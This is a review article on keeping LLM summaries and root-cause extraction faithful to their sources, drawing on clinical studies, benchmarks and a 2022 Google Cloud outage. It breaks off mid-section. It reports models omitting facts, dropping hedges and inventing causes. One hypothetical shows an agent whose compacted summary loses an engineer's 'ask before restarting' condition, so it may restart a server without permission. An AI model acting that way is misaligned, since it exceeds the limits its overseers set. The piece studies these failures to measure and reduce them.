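# Keeping LLM summaries and root-cause extraction faithful to their sources

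## What faithful summaries and supported causes are

Summarisation means writing a shorter text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Information extraction means filling in fixed fields, such as a date, a diagnosis or a root cause, from free text. Hospitals, legal teams and engineering departments use large language models (LLMs) for both tasks, working from patient records, case files and reports of technical incidents. Older summarising programs mostly copied whole sentences from the original, whereas LLMs write new ones. According to *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, copied sentences preserve the facts but often read badly, while new sentences read well but can depart from the original.

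The *source* is the text or record that the model receives, and the *output* is what the model writes. People usually read the output because they have no time for the source, so they cannot tell if the output omits a fact they needed or gives a cause for an event when the source gave none.

### Faithfulness and truth

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the output and the source, whether or not the source is true. Agreement with the world is a separate property, which researchers call factuality. Suppose a nurse enters a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record. A summary that lists the allergy is faithful but false. A summary that omits it is right about the patient but unfaithful, and its readers won't learn that the record needs correcting.

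*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true answer that contradicts its source. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, the field's usual word for content that a model makes up, because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates a model must first settle what counts as the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. In their summarisation example, the source is the only authority, and outside knowledge must not override it.

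Clinicians have reason to be uncomfortable with this rule. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers didn't want summaries to repeat a source's errors. But a model that silently corrects its source relies on knowledge that the reader can't see or check. Attributing claims to their source mostly solves this problem. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for the error of presenting a speaker's words as fact. For example, "The caller said that he had restarted the server" remains accurate even if he was mistaken, unlike "The caller had restarted the server."

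Researchers have also disagreed about the opposite case, a true statement that the source lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. The paper defends such additions where they are factual and improve the summary, and the journalists' own summaries often contain them. Yet over 90% of the models' additions from outside the articles were wrong. Those models are obsolete, and the percentage does not carry over to current ones. But someone who has only the summary still cannot tell the right additions from the wrong ones, which is a good reason to keep to the stricter rule for a medical record or an incident report.

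### Contradictions, additions, omissions and lost qualifications

A source supports a claim if it meets the test of *entailment*, meaning that a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. For example, a report that an outage ran from 08:30 to 14:00 entails that it lasted more than five hours, so a summary can include that claim even if it doesn't appear in the report. The exact passage cited as support for a claim is called an *evidence span*, which in this example is the two times.

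A contradiction, or intrinsic hallucination, conflicts with the source. In an example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. An *unsupported claim* is a statement in the output that the source neither states nor implies. If it doesn't contradict the source, researchers call it an extrinsic hallucination. The survey's example is a summary reporting that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't verify it from the article.

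Summaries leave things out by design, so defining an omission requires deciding which facts are important. A *critical fact* is one whose loss or change could alter what a reader of the summary decides, and an *omission* is a critical fact in the source that the summary leaves out. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, describes a patient who tells his doctor that he feels hot all the time. A consultation note that leaves out this complaint could lead to a misdiagnosis, even if every sentence in the note is correct. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, judges each source sentence on salience and coverage. *Salience* is how much the sentence's content deserves a place in the summary. *Coverage* is whether that content appears there, scored as 0 for absent, 1 for indirectly reflected and 2 for directly stated. A salient sentence without coverage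 is a candidate omission. Salience depends on the purpose of the text, which, as Reiter points out, determines what content must be present.

A summary loses a qualification when it keeps a fact but drops the words that limited it, as when "probable pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), another work on detecting omissions, lists missing qualifications with missing decisions, numbers and conditions, all of which can leave a summary supported but incomplete. Dropping "probable" also introduces an unsupported claim, because the source does not entail that the patient has pneumonia. Liu and colleagues similarly require anyone who splits a text into claims for checking to keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true".

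Published definitions differ on these points, which matters when comparing scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues count omission as a breach of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues look only for words in the summary that the source does not support, so a summary with a dangerous omission can pass their test. Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for claims that are false according to the reference and use a third label, "unknown", for claims that the reference cannot settle. Under that scheme, an invented root cause might be labeled "unknown" instead of "hallucination", unless the evaluator also assumes that the source is complete.

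### Stated and inferred causes

A *stated cause* is a cause given in the source for an event, while an *inferred cause* is one that the model adds. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) includes a short text in which athletes spend extra time at the training facility, coaches notice better attitudes, and competition results exceed expectations. Most readers sensibly conclude that practice improved the results, but the text is equally consistent with weaker opponents.

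A text can state a cause without using the word "because". *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a collection of passages from biomedical abstracts, separates explicit causality, which is signalled by a causal word or phrase, from implicit causality, which comes from the meaning of the sentence or its context. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The vase fell and broke", which contains no causal word, yet hardly anyone could accept the sentence and doubt that the fall broke the vase. A causal reading of the athletes example is much easier to doubt, and where to draw the line between the two cases is a matter of judgement.

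Whether an inferred cause is an error depends on the task. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, instructs annotators not to count any direct, indirect or root cause in a summary as a hallucination. A reasonable guess about why a character left town may be acceptable in a plot summary, but an equally reasonable guess in a "root cause" field can lead an engineer to repair the wrong component.

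### The Google support outage of July 2022

Google Cloud's status page (2022) describes an outage on 18 July 2022 that prevented all Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers from attaching files to support cases, though they could still create cases. It lasted 5 hours 30 minutes, from 08:30 to 14:00 US Pacific time. Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they worked on a fix. The cause was a configuration change to the Global Service Load Balancer, which directs traffic to Google's servers. The change moved servers to new addresses, but the server that handled attachments was not ready to move. Rolling back the change ended the outage.

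Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, include the incident in a public collection of 950 cloud incident reports. They wanted to know whether models can predict causes, so they removed the sentences that gave the cause away and kept the configuration change as the reference answer, which the model in their example missed. Prediction of this sort calls for an inferred cause. Filling in a root-cause field from a report calls for a stated one, and two versions of a short source, condensed from Google's account, separate the tasks. The first contains the cause:

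> On 18 July 2022, from 08:30 to 14:00 US Pacific time, customers could create support cases but could not attach files to them. The failure affected 100% of users. Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they worked on the problem. A configuration change in the load balancer had made the file upload service unreachable.

The second is identical except that it lacks the last sentence:

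> On 18 July 2022, from 08:30 to 14:00 US Pacific time, customers could not attach files to support cases. The failure affected 100% of users, but they could still create cases. Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they worked on the problem.

The right entry under "root cause" is the configuration change in the load balancer if the source includes the cause sentence, and "not stated" if it doesn't. Without that sentence, even "configuration change" would be wrong, although it is true, because it could only have come from a guess or from training on Google's public report. Switching off the attachment feature is a tempting wrong answer for both versions because it also kept customers from attaching files, but the engineers did it in response to the failure. Both versions omit the rollback because a sentence about undoing a load balancer change would reveal the cause almost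 as plainly as the deleted sentence.

The reference answer in *CloudIR-Bench* itself omits a qualification. It attributes "intermittent failures for users uploading files" to the change, whereas Google Cloud reports such failures only for some users and only in the initial phase.

### How firmly a source gives a cause

Google's status page also shows how a provisional cause can later be confirmed. The updates of 18 July describe the symptom and say that engineers are investigating. A preliminary report of 3 August names the load balancer change as the cause "from preliminary analysis" and says that the information may change. The final report of 11 August gives it as the root cause without reservation. A model given the page on 4 August should have called the cause provisional, but a model given it after the final report should not have.

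A *finding* is a conclusion that the source's author presents as established. A hypothesis is one that the author presents as possible or provisional. Sources can also name a contributing factor, report a dispute, deny a cause or give none at all. Invented sentences about the outage illustrate the possibilities:

| Standing of the cause | Wording in the source | Right entry under "root cause" |
|---|---|---|
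| Finding | "The configuration change made the upload service unreachable." | Configuration change |
| Hypothesis | "We suspect the configuration change." | Configuration change (suspected) |
| Contributing factor | "Incomplete testing contributed to the failure." | Not stated; incomplete testing contributed |
| Disputed | "The network team blames a full disk; the storage team blames the configuration change." | Disputed: full disk or configuration change |
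| Denied | "The configuration change did not cause the failure." | Not stated; configuration change ruled out |
| Not stated | "Engineers are investigating." | Not stated |

Denials need particular care because they contain the same words as assertions. Hagen and colleagues found that models whose training data lacked denials tended to read "A does not cause B" as a claim that A does cause B. They also count as denials statements that B would have been equally likely without A, that B happened despite A, or that A and B coincided. Sometimes the denial is outside the causal clause, as in "It is falsely believed that X caused Y", an example from Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar (2026), in *Shrome at Touché*. Hagen and colleagues also class "there is no evidence that A causes B" as a denial. That reading is too strong for an incident report, where investigators may write it because they have not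 looked yet, so it is better for a summary to keep the original wording.

### Precision, recall, AUROC and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a summary contains four unsupported claims. A checker flags five claims, three of which are unsupported. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, 3/5 or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, 3/4 or 0.75. Researchers often combine the two as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

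The same measures apply to a model that extracts causes, and averaging them can hide very different behaviour. Saklad and colleagues had models reconstruct cause-and-effect diagrams from academic papers. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.305 on the links. Most of the links it proposed had support in the paper or its diagram, but it recovered less than a third of the diagram's links, weighted by importance. Kunle-John and colleagues observed the reverse when they asked Llama-3.3-70B which passages contained a causal relation. Its recall was 0.64 and its precision was 0.30, so it flagged more than two passages wrongly for every one it flagged correctly.

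The checker may be a fixed rule, a person, or another model. In a *second-model review*, a different model from the one that wrote the output judges it against the source. *Residual error* is the share of outputs still wrong after all checks. If 10 of 100 summaries are wrong and 8 of those are caught and fully corrected, the residual error is 2%.

Many checkers produce a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Suppose two unsupported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsupported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold for flagging claims. In this example,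 lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches both errors instead of one, with one false alarm either way.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers read the same 20 passages and each marks two as causal, with one passage marked by both. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 0.90. Two people who each marked a tenth of the passages at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

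Kunle-John and colleagues' annotators agreed on 90% of passages about whether a causal relation was present, but kappa was only 0.48 because about 87% of the passages contained none. Tran and colleagues report kappas of 0.89 to 0.91 for labelling summaries, root causes and mitigations in Microsoft's and Google's incident reports, but 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub's and Atlassian's. Agreement on the same task therefore varies with the documents. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that human raters often agree poorly on faithfulness, so the human labels used to calculate a checker's precision, recall or AUROC also contain errors.

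## How summaries lose or distort critical facts

Much of the evidence on lost and altered facts comes from medicine, where doctors have compared model-written summaries with the records they summarize. Language model researchers have studied invented content far more than missing content. Reiter searched the papers from ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission".

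### What doctors found in clinical summaries

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected physicians' comments on a summarising tool built into the record system at UC San Diego Health. In 2024, ten physicians tried the tool on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 46 complaints about missing information, 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information, and 71 positive remarks. One physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. In another case, a narrowed heart valve was "severe" in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary.

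These counts come from comments, so they include only what the physicians noticed and chose to write down. A physician can catch "moderate" by checking one word against the record, but would notice the missing transplant assessment only by already knowing about it or reading the notes. The real gap between omissions and hallucinations may therefore be wider than 46 to 5.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarize the doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department, without adding anything that was not in the notes. Two trainee doctors checked each summary section by section. They found omissions of relevant information in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42%, and inaccuracies, mostly contradictions of the note, in 10%. Only 33% had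 no errors.

The hallucinations behind the 42% include 15 guesses by GPT-4 at words the hospital had blanked out to remove identifying details. Many others were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return, which often suited the patient but did not appear in the note. Excluding both groups raises the error-free share from 33% to 47%. The guesses are partly a product of the experiment, since a hospital would not usually blank out its own records, but they include the most dangerous error. GPT-4 filled one gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

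A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The mean was 0.57, with omissions averaging 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Two omissions scored 4, which indicates potential permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure, and another left out a measurement of the pressure inside the patient's eye.

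Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that a model wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 450 notes sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, meaning the transcript did not support them. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were omissions, meaning they held relevant content that the note lacked. The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

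Both percentages average over good and bad configurations. One experiment, which added a step before the note was written, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, so 1.47% is not the error rate of any one system. The authors also had a commercial interest in the outcome because they were evaluating their own pipeline and, according to the study's preprint, worked at Tortus AI.

A newer tool showed the same pattern in a 2026 hospital deployment. The software drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays, and doctors were free to ignore the drafts (Stanford University, 2026). Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the summaries. TechTarget reports that they flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated about 88% as having no potential for harm.

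Searching deliberately for omissions finds many more than this kind of feedback does. In the evaluation of *OmitEHR*, software picked out possible omissions from Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital admissions, and two clinicians checked the highest-ranked ones against the full notes. They confirmed a mean of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This count is generous because it includes omissions that only one clinician confirmed, but it could also leave out real omissions that were ranked too low for the clinicians to see.

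### Choosing what to keep

Anyone who summarises a hospital stay has to leave out most of the record. *OmitEHR* used a model to compare 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes with clinicians' summaries of the same admissions. The model classified 63.5% of the sentences as having no counterpart in the summary, 30.5% as having an indirect one, and 5.9% as appearing there directly. A model that writes such a summary has to choose hundreds of times whether to include or omit something, and models' judgements of clinical relevance often differ from physicians'.

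What a summary should include also depends on the reader. The tool in San Diego used one fixed prompt for every department, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the omissions, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians need different information from a record. Even two doctors from the same specialty can disagree about what is missing. The reviewers of the San Francisco summaries initially agreed on 95.8% of their judgements about inaccuracies, but on 91.9% of those about omissions.

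Losses can also vary with the type of case. Rickman's *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* tests whether summaries of criminal-justice texts, such as sentencing remarks and offending histories, keep the facts that bear on risk. Six small models from 2024 and 2025 kept 93% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. GPT-4o mini fell from 93% to 72%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 95% to 94%. Good results on routine cases therefore don't show that a model will do as well on serious ones.

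The terrorism figure depends on the matching rule. It dropped ten percentage points, to 74%, when Rickman counted a fact as kept if its wording was similar enough to the expected answer, instead of requiring an exact match. Rickman also reports an odds ratio of 0.4. The odds of keeping a fact, meaning the number of facts kept for each fact lost, fell from about 13 to about 5. Rickman reads the ratio as meaning that terrorism summaries were 40% as likely to include a given fact, but the probability fell by only about a tenth.

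### Length limits and long sources

A length limit makes the choice harder because each fact that stays takes space from another. But longer summaries don't necessarily omit less. Williams and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whose summaries had a median length of about 370 words, compared with 235 for GPT-4. The omission rates were similar, with omissions in 50% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries and 47% of GPT-4's.

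Human writers seem to use the space in a summary better than models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models. The human summaries condensed the source more, yet raters judged them more informative. One reason may be that models include trivial details. A physician in San Diego complained that the summary for a colonoscopy patient listed bunions and chicken pox.

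Some facts never reach the model. The San Diego tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), including both the notes and the summary. Physicians mentioned this or similar technical limits 27 times in their comments, and one said a summary could draw on only two notes. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model received a note and left it out or never received it. Newer models accept far longer texts (Kahl and colleagues give 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1), though more input can also lead to errors.

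It is less clear how much a fact's position matters once the whole source fits in the context window. The San Francisco audit cannot settle this, since it excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more and the median note had about 800 words. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers, who reorganise the material. This could do harm when the decisive fact comes late. For example, Google did not confirm the cause of its July 2022 outage on its status page until 24 days later.

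### Separate events that run together

A record describes the same patient or system at several moments, and a summary can attach a fact to the wrong moment. In two of the San Francisco summaries, GPT-4 reported an interim plan as the final plan. At the change of shift, one patient's plan was to wait for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry, but the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. Another summary said that a patient had received acetaminophen, which a doctor had ordered but nobody had given. Both errors are hard to spot because the words come from the note.

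Models can also combine details that belong to different things. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined reports of thrombectomies, operations that remove a clot from an artery, and found hallucination rates of 23–25%. Of these hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and another 31% were errors about which vessel the doctors had reopened. The study attributes these errors to the way such reports repeat "left", "right" and vessel names, which gives a model many chances to pair the wrong terms.

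General practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* noticed a similar weakness in software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They said the summaries tended to be worse when the patient raised several complaints or more people took part, although some found that the tool separated complaints well. The interviews recorded impressions and did not measure an error rate.

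### Dropped hedges and conditions

Lost qualifications can make a conclusion broader than the one in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by 10 models. They looked for three kinds of change:

- A statement about a specific group or quantity becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
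- The past tense, which describes what happened in one sample, becomes the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

In one original conclusion, the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

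Peters and Chin-Yee also tested whether asking for accuracy would help. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries of the same abstracts that contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
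| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the models, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90. The 95% confidence interval was 1.11 to 3.26, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test this explanation. Randomness in the model's choice of words had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

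Some of the broad conclusions counted in this study would not mislead a reader. For example, few doctors would act differently if "did not result in significantly more" became "does not significantly increase". The percentages therefore measure how often models broaden the wording, and only some of those cases involve a critical fact. Developers have also replaced all of these models since testing, which ended in March 2025. The finding about prompts is still a good reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

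### Summaries of summaries

Many summaries are based on earlier summaries. A discharge letter may draw on daily notes, which condense examinations and conversations. If one step loses a fact, the next can't restore it unless the writer goes back to the original. For instance, the reference answer in *CloudIR-Bench* omits that the intermittent failures affected only some users, so anyone writing a summary using only that answer would miss this fact too.

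Asgari and colleagues compared notes that a model wrote with and without first breaking the transcript down into short facts. Across 25 notes, the extra step raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25, major omissions from 24 to 47, and minor omissions from 114 to 188. A short fact can lose the surrounding conversation that made its meaning clear, and the model may then guess at the connection. The experiment does not show which of the two steps caused the additional errors, and 25 consultations are a small sample.

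AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, face the same problem when they summarize their own work. When the record of that work outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, some agents replace the older part with a summary and continue from there. Suppose an engineer begins a session with "Find out why uploads are failing, but don't restart the server without asking me." Hours later, the agent's summary records the goal and the tests so far but omits the condition, so the agent may restart the server without asking. The condition was critical but easy to lose because it had played no part in the work up to that point.

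### When unsupported claims are the main problem

In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), unsupported claims were a bigger problem than omissions. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and health insurers. The prompts forbade the models to add information and told them to acknowledge missing data. An annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the worst mean score, 1.55, which implies that at least 37 of the 51 summaries scored below 3 on that aspect. Factual accuracy was next worst at 2.29, and selective reporting scored 2.71.

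The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from one annotator and 51 summaries, but the contrast with the hospital studies makes sense. A hospital record contains far more than a summary can hold, so the model must leave out a lot and will sometimes leave out the wrong thing. The source for each trial was only seven fields from a public registry, such as the title, the number of participants and the results, so the model had less to omit. It also had more reason to add information, because it had to write 150 to 200 words for readers with particular needs. Insurers, for example, want to know how a treatment compares with others, which a registry entry may not include.

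The ratio of omissions to hallucinations depends on how they are counted as well as on the task. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, an average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one, which drops to 3.4 to one if only major errors count. The study's percentages, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, give a ratio of only a little over two to one. This is because the first is a share of transcript sentences and the second a share of note sentences, and the transcripts were almost four times as long.

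The error rate also depends on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. The 191 unsupported sentences made up 1.47% of all sentences, but if each had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have contained at least one. The true share of notes was probably lower, because some must have contained several such sentences. Williams and colleagues also found a rate of 42% for GPT-4's emergency summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Without the unit of counting, a reader can't tell how much of that range reflects real differences in quality.

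### Human and model summaries

Comparing models with people helps show how much the models' errors matter. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on material that included very long documents, science articles and European legal texts. Three people rated each summary without knowing its source. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Someone who judges summaries by how well they read could therefore easily prefer a less faithful one.

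Expert summaries also did better in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scientific conclusions, which compared models' summaries of medical articles with those specialists wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a summary containing them were almost five times as high for the models as for the specialists.

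Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research which found that clinicians' own notes contain an average of at least one error and four omissions each. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the AI summary received a higher overall rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should therefore compare the model's summaries with those its own staff write under normal working conditions, which may be much worse than those of a specialist journal.

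Some scoring methods also penalize human writers for adding true background information. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that human summaries of science articles scored below the average of the five models when checked only against the source, but their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge. The instructions for that set had invited writers to explain technical terms, so the additions were part of the task. In a summary of a medical record or incident report, the same additions would be unsupported claims.

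### Hallucination rates of current models

Public rankings cover newer models than the clinical studies do, but they measure less. Vectara publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries. It has moved the leaderboard to a larger and harder set of documents intended for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so rates from the old and new sets are not comparable. The leaderboard has relied on a model called HHEM to detect hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), detectors of this type struggle on a difficult set of hand-labelled summaries. Small differences between models on the leaderboard may therefore come from the detector's mistakes.

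*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests whether models reading long documents invent evidence for a figure that the document does not contain. Its 204 questions use material at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. In results from August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, answered 100% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test comes from a commercial analyst and is closer to filling in a form than to writing a summary, but it shows that some recent models still supply a figure when the document contains none.

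Neither test counts omissions, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. "Customers could not attach files to support cases" is a faithful summary of the Google outage and would score zero for hallucinations, but it leaves out how long the outage lasted, how many customers it affected and what caused it.

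## How unsupported causes come to be stated as findings

When a source gives no cause, a form with a field for the cause has a visible gap, unlike a summary, and a model will usually fill it. It may use an earlier event, a related fact, a cause that the source denies, or the usual cause of similar incidents. Most experiments on these errors use tasks other than summarising. In some, the models had no source to read. In others, the researchers had removed the cause from the source and wanted the models to guess it. Experiments that test guessing count "not stated" as a failure, even though it is the right answer when summarising a source that gives no cause.

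Researchers noticed the problem soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hagen and colleagues link made-up answers about causes to weak causal reasoning, citing a 2023 evaluation by Gao, Ding and colleagues called *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*

### Taking an earlier event for the cause

Reports usually describe events in the order they happened, and causes come before effects, so any earlier event could be the cause of a later one, but order alone doesn't establish that it is. Hagen and colleagues adopted three conditions for their annotation rules, which Cécile Grivaz proposed in 2010: the effect cannot happen before the cause, it must be less likely without the cause, and it can only rarely bring about the cause in turn. "He came home and his mailbox is empty" fails the second condition, because the mailbox would be just as empty if he had stayed out.

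Models can also get the order of events wrong. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose faults in cloud software and found explanations in which the supposed cause came after its effect. The Qwen models made this error more often than the others. Neither paper measured how often a model turns a plain sequence of events into a cause, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect.

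### Taking a related fact for an explanation

A source may contain a true statement that sounds like the cause but isn't. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests how well models handle such statements, using 3,008 questions from school textbooks, exams and online teaching materials. Each question pairs an assertion with a reason, and the model must judge whether the reason explains the assertion. In one question, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls the coordination of movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and concern the brain, but the second does not explain the first. The researchers tested 21 models that anyone can download and run.

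In 718 of the questions, both statements were true but the one given as the reason did not explain the other. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 36% of these false explanations and Gemma 3 27B accepted 64%. Models did better when one of the statements was false. Qwen3 14B, for example, rejected 94% of those pairs, but only 76% of the pairs in which both statements were true and unconnected. Root-cause extraction resembles the case with two true statements, which is harder, because most statements in an incident report are true and few give the cause.

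Similarity between the paired statements may be part of the reason. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar scored how close in meaning the two statements in each pair were. The false explanations that Qwen3 14B accepted had a mean similarity of 0.580, against 0.547 for those it rejected. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was 0.07 to 0.08. Genuine explanations were also closer to their assertions than false ones, so similarity is a weak but real clue that an explanation is genuine. False explanations that resemble genuine ones may therefore be harder to reject.

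The paper also concludes that larger models accept explanations too readily. The Llama models fit this pattern. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, accepted 13% of the false explanations but only 12% of the genuine ones, so it was answering "no" to nearly everything. The Gemma 3 models don't fit, because the 4-billion and 27-billion versions both accepted 64% of the false explanations. Some of the questions concern reasons that are not causes, such as the rule that two angles forming a straight line add up to 180°.

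### Reading a denial as a claim

Hagen and colleagues measured how often RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, mistakes a denied cause for a stated one. They trained it on news sentences that either did or did not state a cause, then tested it on 105 sentences that denied one. RoBERTa labelled 50 of them as stating a cause. When they trained it on a collection that included denials, the number fell to 3.

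RoBERTa made this error more often on denials that the researchers had written by altering the original training sentences. It labelled 492 of about 800 of these as causes, or 61%, compared with 48% in the test above. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned from "A causes B" may be more likely to read "A does not cause B" as a causal claim. If so, models are most likely to misread denials of common causes. An engineer who writes "This was not a configuration error" is usually ruling out the cause colleagues would suspect first.

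The 48% does not carry over to current LLMs, which are far larger than RoBERTa, but the same paper describes a related difficulty with larger models. It reports that a plan to have language models rewrite causal sentences as denials was dropped after preliminary attempts. The models often changed too much of the sentence, missed some of the causal statements, or turned the denial into a claim of prevention. In an incident report, that last error would change "the restart did not cause the data loss" to "the restart prevented the data loss", which is a new and unsupported causal claim.

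### Supplying the usual cause

Models learn from many accounts of failures whose causes are known. When a source describes a familiar failure without giving a cause, a model can fill the gap with the familiar explanation. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) studied what models have learned about causes by giving them no source. They asked 12 open models whether one item directly causes another, for every ordered pair of items in each of six published cause-and-effect diagrams from medicine, ecology, public health and industry. With five versions of the prompt, they asked about 2.5 million questions in total.

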